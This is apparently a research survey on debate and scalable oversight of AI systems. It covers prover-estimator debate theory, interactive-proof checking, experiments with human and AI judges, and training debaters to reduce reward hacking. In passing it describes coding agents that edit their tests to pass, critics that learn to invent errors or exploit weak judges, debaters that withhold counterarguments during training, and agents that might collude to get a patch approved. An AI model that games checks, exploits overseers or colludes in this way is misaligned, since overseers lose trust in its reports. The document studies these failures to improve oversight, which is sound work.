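Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and only one is false.

#### What labels can do about it

Every inference in the logical version is valid, so only the premises are open to attack. With perfect labels, the honest debater would know to look for an undermining attack and would see the 1,024 places where it might belong, but would not know which one is right.

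Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one of an argument's n steps is faulty and a judge checks k different steps, the chance of finding the fault is k/n. In a hundred-step argument, 20 checks find the fault 20% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires 90 checks. A long argument can also contain an error even when each step looks reliable. If a hundred steps are each 99% likely to be correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

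A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had 20 to 30 claims even when only partly written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what fits in the much smaller complexity class MA, which roughly covers problems with proofs short enough to write out in full for a judge who can make random checks.

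Clear labels help when a debater knows where the flaw is, because the other side can't hide the faulty step and the judge can rule on it without reading the rest. They also help when a program can check every step. Lean's kernel can check all 1,024 steps of a proof, so a debater can't hide a mistake among them. The hard cases are arguments that are too long for people to check and too informal for a program.

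### Prover-estimator debate

In the earlier rules, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, changes who has to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. A debate runs as follows:

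1. Alice answers "yes" or "no" to the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case. The result determines a payment between Alice and Bob.
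5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0. Alice's payoff in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ · a · (m − p),

and Bob's is the negative of this. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The number a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The constant ρ measures how fragile an argument may be, and it makes the stakes grow each round.

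Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into four parts and claiming that each contains none. Bob says the number is certainly not prime, exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and each is 75% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check. She then picks one part and says 75% is too low. If the judge could check that part directly, she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would need some information about where the factor is.

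If Bob lies, an honest Alice can catch him, because his probabilities will either become inconsistent with one another or reach the judge and turn out to be wrong. Later rewards are larger to outweigh anything he gained from the lie in earlier rounds. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. When Bob plays well, this is almost her only reward, and she is more likely to get it by answering correctly.

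#### Stable and fragile arguments

Honest arguments win under these rules only if they are stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated, the errors change the overall answer with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the majority is overturned every time, so ρ = 4. An argument with a hundred steps that all have to be correct has ρ = 100, because if exactly one step fails each time, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion always wrong.

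The main theorem makes two guarantees:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and uses ρ-stable splits, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is the proportion of questions she answers correctly, and η is as small as one likes. Bob's strategy needs a circuit whose size grows in proportion to q·2³�q·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each part of the circuit may consult Alice's strategy.

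A second theorem concerns the result of training. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds with his best one, and Alice can't gain much by changing hers. If she can answer the subclaims and keep the argument stable on nearly all questions, she will answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε depends on how closely these conditions are met.

Only the guarantee for honest arguments requires stability. If Alice uses a fragile argument, Bob can still hold down her payoff, so the system may reject a true claim but has no general weakness for false ones. However, the guarantee against false claims is an average over many questions, and the cost of Bob's strategy rises very quickly with the number of subclaims. The factor 2³�q is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. (The 2025 version had an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors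 corrected it in 2026 by changing the definition of stability.)

#### Honest arguments that lose

The guarantee doesn't cover many mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could check such claims with Lean and use debate for the rest. The guarantee also excludes answers that Alice knows but can't support with subclaims she can answer. Barnes and Christiano expected this to be common, since experts often rely on experience they can't turn into a step-by-step argument for a layperson.

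For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine Alice supplying enough tests that the code would probably still be sound if a few of them were uninformative. That suits the claim that a patch usually works, but it is less suited to "this patch never deletes an active customer's record", which a single exception makes false. If Alice can defend that claim only by going through 200 places in the code, all of which have to be right, then ρ = 200 and she may lose even though the patch is safe. This is a serious restriction because overseers care about many claims of this kind.

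The protocol also lacks cross-examination. In a 2025 outline of a safety case based on debate, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pointed out that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might not notice. The institute hoped that later protocols would combine this protocol's approach with cross-examination.

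### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a more active role. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the split is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or chooses a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she counted as support must then be wrong or misreported, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to that fragility instead.

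Choosing a subclaim is an undermining move. The fragility objection comes closest to undercutting, since it targets the step from the papers to the conclusion and doesn't require Bob to find a bad paper. It isn't quite an undercut in the usual sense, because if all 50 papers support the claim, the majority does too. Bob argues that nobody should rely on 50 error-prone judgments when one mistake would reverse the result.

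With d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run of the debate. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. If each claim has 99 subclaims, searching every branch would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, leaves. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which makes training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgments and has no information about how people reach them. Getting past the limit on fragile arguments would therefore take more knowledge about the judgments, or a way to check the steps without them.

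### Learning to win

Proving that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge decides as they go. In some of the cases it constructs, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes.

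One error by the judge can also lead to many mistakes by the learner. For any constant m above 1, Lechner and colleagues give cases where the best learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge, but k misjudged debates cause a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, and its error rate eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases and may be rare, but they make the accuracy of the final judgment more important than it seems when debate is described as leaving the judge one easy leaf to check.

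UK AISI adds that a debater might deliberately avoid some good counterarguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Its safety case would need evidence that this isn't happening, and in 2025 the institute didn't know how to get that evidence.

### One person questioning one model

An overseer may have only the agent that wrote the patch, with no rival to argue against it. This resembles consultancy, the setup usually compared with debate, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. In an interactive proof, a standard idea from complexity theory, a weak verifier can reach a reliable verdict by questioning a powerful prover it doesn't have to trust.

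In the main example, a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning starts, the organizer lists all J requirements, for example that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organizer draws a requirement at random, requests the relevant entries from the model, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, regardless of the model's answers.

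People also make mistakes when they check. If the organizer performs each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by q̄ after each passed check, and accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. One failed check means rejection, and so does running out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. It accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, where a is the chance that the model answers each question adequately and K is the number of checks needed. (In the full theorem, a and c can vary between rounds.)

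For a long list of 100 requirements, with 90% reliable checking and δ = 0.05, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. The guarantee for true claims is then worthless, because 0.9³³² is practically zero. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, at the same reliability, miss a given conflict at most 1% of the time. A long list poses the same difficulty as finding one faulty step in a long argument.

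Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error anywhere in the answer. Freivalds' check, for example, tests whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by multiplying both sides of AB = C by a random vector and comparing the results. Even if only one entry of C is wrong, the check catches the error at least half the time. Under the human reliability that Zhang and colleagues assume, five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying A and B out once is an exact method, but under the same assumptions a person doing it would accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because the longer calculation leaves more room for mistakes. Nobody has measured these reliabilities in people, and the paper's simulations use language models as verifiers.

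The overseer can also follow up on anything suspicious, but those questions count towards the guarantee only if they have a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest mixing them with random checks. If only half the questions are chosen at random, the organizer needs roughly twice as many passes.

The method requires a complete list of requirements and records that the model can't change. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, so the method doesn't cover "the patch is safe" as stated. An overseer could still use it to check the premise that all the tests ran and passed, by drawing tests at random and comparing each with a protected log. This would not settle whether passing the tests is enough to make the patch safe.

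## Whether judges decide better after a debate

Proofs about debate show what ideal debaters could achieve, but experiments are needed to tell whether real judges decide better after a debate. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy.

The first positive results came from debates about a text that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories. Human debaters had the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive in the same kind of task,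 and Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges then answered correctly 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. Later that year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tried questions with no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer those questions directly.

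Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancies, where the text was hidden from judges, to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A second debater can easily help by quoting the missing passage, which the judge knows is genuine. An overseer would benefit in the same way if the agent left the test log out of its report and a critic supplied it. If the overseer already has the log, the critic has to contribute something else.

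### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it constrained an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

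In experiments with 507 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged a debate alone. Among those who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence increased.

These percentages work out to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so only 15 more people were right after the debate than before. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could have come from people guessing again. This is less of a concern for another group, whose members read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion added nothing. Debate probably helped these people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

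Of the judges who read debates on the question they had to answer, 61% were right, but the figure was 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the others for further checks.

AI judges gave much less consistent results. The table shows the accuracy of six of them when Carro and colleagues gave them no starting belief.

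| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already knew the relevant facts and so learned little from the debate. A judge who can't read the story, by contrast, starts near 50% accuracy and has much more room to improve.

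They also prompted AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Debate shifted Claude Sonnet 4's answers further toward whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy with false beliefs from 4% to 20%. It's hard to tell whether these results reflect bias, because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they saw strong reasons. The models may just have resolved those instructions differently.

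Using several AI judges didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate without having to agree, a judge that was the only one with the right answer switched to the wrong one 26% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, though the reversal is somewhat uncertain for panels of three.

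Each debater in this experiment argued for an assigned conclusion, so its case always rebutted the other side's. A debater could also deny its opponent's premises or say that they didn't support the conclusion. Carro and colleagues neither restricted nor counted these objections, so we can't tell which kind changed people's minds.

#### When people know what the AI concluded

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It had little chance to affect the 2023 experiment, because the judge began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An overseer reviewing a patch, however, has reason to believe from the start that it is safe, because the agent has said so and is usually right.

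In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, after talking to an early GPT model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three questions in four. Half of them first read a language model's arguments for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups were less accurate than the model, which got 75% right. But reading both arguments did make people defer less to the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the other group. People who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model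 got wrong, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Arguments for both sides may therefore be most useful when an error would be serious, even if they leave average accuracy unchanged.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictory information, combined what they learned from different questions, or both. Drawing out contradictions resembles undermining, since a contradiction shows that at least one of the model's statements is false. It would work less well on a model whose false statements are consistent with each other.

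The second experiment came closer to testing help with a particular type of attack. Its 106 participants each got 48 questions, with GPT-4's answer and about 20 minutes for online research per question. Half the participants also got six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Most of these were about the answer's premises. For a Lojban translation, for example, they asked what two of the words meant and whether the opening phrase was correct.

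The research questions did not help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for the rest. For each wrong answer, experts had judged that at least one of the six questions would probably lead a layperson in a useful direction, but often fewer than half would. People may have spent their time confirming premises that were true. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. These results are evidence against giving overseers a general list of premises to check, but they are weaker evidence about a critic who identifies one premise and explains why it is false.

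### What a critic can add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge had access to everything the debaters could see. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Another copy of the model, the critic, either agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its own answer to the judge. This is a fairer comparison than the 2023 one because no model had to argue against its own assessment.

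The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
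| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. That is the improvement an overseer most needs. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help judges as much as the critic did, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from extra computing power.

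Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as something to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. Both conditions failed together, so the five pairings can't show which one matters more. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge, which also fits these results.

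The critics used more than one kind of attack. In programming, they could rebut a solution by giving an input for which the program produced the wrong output, like the trial run that deleted records. On the puzzles, they pointed to an inconsistency in one of the grids or proposed a different rule. An inconsistency could undermine the proposer's rule or rebut its final answer, depending on how one writes down the argument. Elasky and colleagues did not compare these objections. The judge could check all of them without solving the whole problem, which may matter more than their type.

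Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements. A single critique is therefore a good substitute for a full debate when checking one answer at a time, and it takes less work.

#### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the debaters need to oppose each other. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended, and could adopt each other's answer. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini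 and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

After a debate, the judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. They did better after reading two independent arguments, which suggests that several rounds of debate did more to confuse these judges than to help them.

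The advantage of cooperation is harder to count as a success for oversight. The two models agreed on all but 13 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models' discussion led them to the right answer. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the right answer. If two copies of the coding agent were both aiming to get their patch approved, they could agree at once, and a judge that accepts shared answers this readily would approve it.

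The paper's definition of a crux includes a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion. This is close to the distinction between undermining and undercutting, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind of crux occurred or which was easiest to resolve. The judge never had to rule on a crux separately.

#### How large the gap should be

For one pair of models, Jiang and colleagues also varied the strength of the judge. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with the stronger ones. The stronger judges may have been able to learn from the conflict.

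Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results and in the 2024 DeepMind experiments. Debate may work best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters. A judge nearly as able as the debaters learns little from them, and a much weaker judge can't tell good objections from bad ones. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 4B both lost accuracy while GPT-5.2 gained.

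The human judges fit this pattern less well, since they presumably knew much less than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited. But people and language models differ in more than ability, and Carro and colleagues didn't vary the ability gap while holding everything else fixed. "Ability" also covers several things, so an overseer who knows very little about databases may still be good at noticing that a critic's quotation doesn't appear in the log.

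### Training models to debate

Debate was originally meant for training AI systems, and a method that adds little to one verdict could still improve a model over thousands of rounds. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that none of the other methods tested showed a significant gain as the models got stronger.

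Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied how debate affects the answers themselves. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, as a coding agent does when it edits its tests. In their summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that learns to pass tests by any means. Reward hacking is a particular danger when one AI model grades another during training, the method called RLAIF.

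Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, whose reward increased with how often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the known answers only to measure the results.

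Without a critic, the model learned to sway the judge by how it wrote. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy in each condition on questions not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
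| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the known one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and a perfect answer check. The two-point gain is small, and it comes from comparing only three training runs without a critic to four with one. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. In areas without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is not much use.

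Debate also still worked when the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training taught it to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers did not test a model that had already learned to deceive, which might behave differently.

#### The objections that the critic learned

The critic's instructions were to find one error that changed the outcome. During training, it developed two main habits. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Objecting to an unjustified claim is undermining, and objecting to a skipped step is closest to undercutting. No other experiment provides as much evidence about which objections work, but this evidence comes from reading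 transcripts, and the researchers did not set out to compare objections.

Undercutting was also at a disadvantage in this game because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a skipped step may still end in the right answer. Even after the critic had shown that the reasoning was faulty, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which Kenton and colleagues note is much harder than recognising an error in one place. If the judge had ruled on whether the argument supported the answer, a good undercut would have been enough to decide the question. For the patch, the corresponding choice is between asking whether it is safe and asking whether the agent has shown that it is safe. An overseer who can postpone deployment should usually ask the second question.

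One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

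When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic invented errors and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. In formal terms, the reply lets the solver defeat a false attack and reinstate its argument. Replies gave no advantage with the normal judge, which agrees with the finding by Elasky and colleagues. Replies may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check an objection alone.

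Kenton and colleagues tested a structured format in which the solver wrote its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one by one. Peak accuracy was lower than in the ordinary version, and the model later exploited the judge more severely. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. But this version had no critic to use the numbers to direct objections at particular steps. The result shows that dividing an answer into steps doesn't by itself protect a weak judge.

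Other training experiments are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and the judge became less reliable. The critic may have had few real errors to find, because the problems were easier and the model could already solve most of them before training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models under prover-estimator rules. Despite the theoretical guarantees, the models settled into strategies that conveyed little information or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

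### Testing one type of attack at a time

None of these experiments assigned debaters to attack only premises, only inferences or only conclusions, so they can't show whether separating these kinds of attack helps a judge. Debaters with fixed sides had to defend rival conclusions, while critics could object to anything.

A direct test could start with a few hundred agent reports on patches, each written as a record of numbered premises, rules and claims. Some reports would have a false premise, such as a test run that never happened. Others would have true premises but apply a rule where an exception holds, such as when the tests were edited. The rest would be sound. Each group would include both safe and dangerous patches, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

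The experimenters would then assign each judge at random to one of five conditions:

- no critic
- a critic who may only dispute premises
- a critic who may only dispute inference steps
- a critic who may only give independent evidence against the conclusion
- a critic who may choose any of these

The same model should write all the critiques, with the same word limit and access to the same files. Judges would answer two questions, whether the patch is safe and whether the report gives good enough reason to think so. If they answered only the first, undercutting would look weak for the same reason it did in the mathematics experiment. Judges would also need to see objections to sound reports. Otherwise, a type of attack that makes people reject every report would appear to work well.

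The same design could test the explanations for the conflicting results. The experimenters could show the log to half the judges and hide it from the rest, record what each judge believed beforehand, and use judges of different ability. They would need many more people than Carro and colleagues had in each group. If each person judges one report, a comparison of two conditions needs about 350 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

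A critic that can choose what to attack is an important comparison because a restricted critic may have nothing useful to say. If an agent edited its tests and truthfully reported that they passed, a critic allowed to attack only the premise that the tests passed would have to stay silent or invent a fault. A critic without that restriction could point out the edit, and the judge could check by comparing the test files.

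## Whether people catch more errors when the argument is laid out

Without a critic, an overseer has to find the edited tests alone. Laying out the agent's argument as a graph might help by showing which premises each conclusion depends on. But a tidy graph might also make a bad argument look well supported. In three recent studies, people saw a model's reasoning in this form, but only one study measured how often they rejected wrong answers.

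### Graphs compared with text

That study is *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 204 people each answered 15 puzzles. About half got verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The rest got visual puzzles, in which they chose the figure that completes a grid. Everyone gave an initial answer, looked at a language model's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. On five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

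Some people read the reasoning as text with headings and bullet points. Others saw a graph with premises and conclusions as nodes and lines showing support or objections. Each node showed a few words, and the full sentence appeared when the user pointed at it. The table shows the effect of the graph compared with the text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | 14 points less often | no significant change |
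| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected a correct answer | no significant change | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

The graph helped people catch errors on the hard verbal puzzles, where they followed the model's wrong answers 20 percentage points less often, but not on the easy ones. Across all the hard verbal puzzles, including those the model got right, the share of good decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) rose by about 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

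On the visual puzzles, the graph described shapes in words, so people had to translate between the picture and the nodes. They spent 28 seconds on each puzzle with the graph and 37 with the text, yet they found the graph more helpful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning seem more credible. The shorter times fit the claim about false understanding. The claim about credibility is less certain, because the graph did not significantly increase how often people followed wrong answers. Its clearest effects were that people rejected more correct answers and found fewer correct answers by themselves.

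For both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that led to worse decisions, so their preferences are a poor guide to which to use. A dispute about whether passing tests show that a patch is safe is closer to the verbal puzzles, which is a point in favour of graphs. But the benefit of graphs for verbal puzzles may depend on the reader. When given the graph, people who said they enjoy demanding thinking showed a larger drop in following wrong answers, but also a larger rise in rejecting correct ones.

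Wang and colleagues derived the text and the graph from the same argument map, so both groups received an argument that a model had already divided into premises and conclusions. This makes the comparison between formats fair, but it means the study can't show whether dividing up the argument helped. The graph also used the same kind of line for every objection, whether it concerned a premise, an inference or a conclusion.

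### What users' ratings can show

The other two studies relied mainly on ratings. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Each person used two systems. One showed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as editable text. The other, Hippo, showed it as a tree of topics, where they could edit, delete or add nodes. Hippo also paused at some nodes to ask about the user's situation.

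On a seven-point scale, people rated their awareness of the model's assumptions at 4.69 with the text and 6.25 with the tree. Their confidence in their decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven people said the tree made them more cautious about the model's final response, and seven said it made them less cautious. One of those who became less cautious said they trusted the response to reflect their feedback. Similarly, an overseer who has corrected one premise of a report might read the rest less carefully.

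*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool built to find faulty steps in a chain of thought. It splits the chain into sentences and uses the PARC method to find the premises of each one. It then checks factual claims against web searches and tests inferences with the Z3 solver. Possible errors appear in red, and red lines show which later steps depend on them.

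In one session, a mathematics student examined a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem. She started from the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two cases and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but none of the participants did the same task with plain text. Like GroundWork's sessions with four professionals, these sessions provide evidence that people liked the tool.

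Chen and colleagues measured the automatic error detector separately, on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Someone using ReasonDiag would therefore have to check about three flags for each real error and would still miss one error in five. The false flags arise partly because the tool flags any inference with an unstated assumption, which would include almost every defeasible step.

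### Do people restore an argument after a successful reply?

An overseer who can see every attack in a dispute still has to work out what follows. Under the grounded semantics, an argument is fully restored once its only attacker is defeated. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people reason this way.

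Twenty people in Dubai read short arguments and rated the conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One argument was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. The attack was that the battery had been changed that day and so was working, and the reply was that the garage had been closed, so nobody had changed it. Across six such sets, the average rating fell from 5.9 for the first argument alone to 4.0 after the attack, then partly recovered to 5.2 after the reply.

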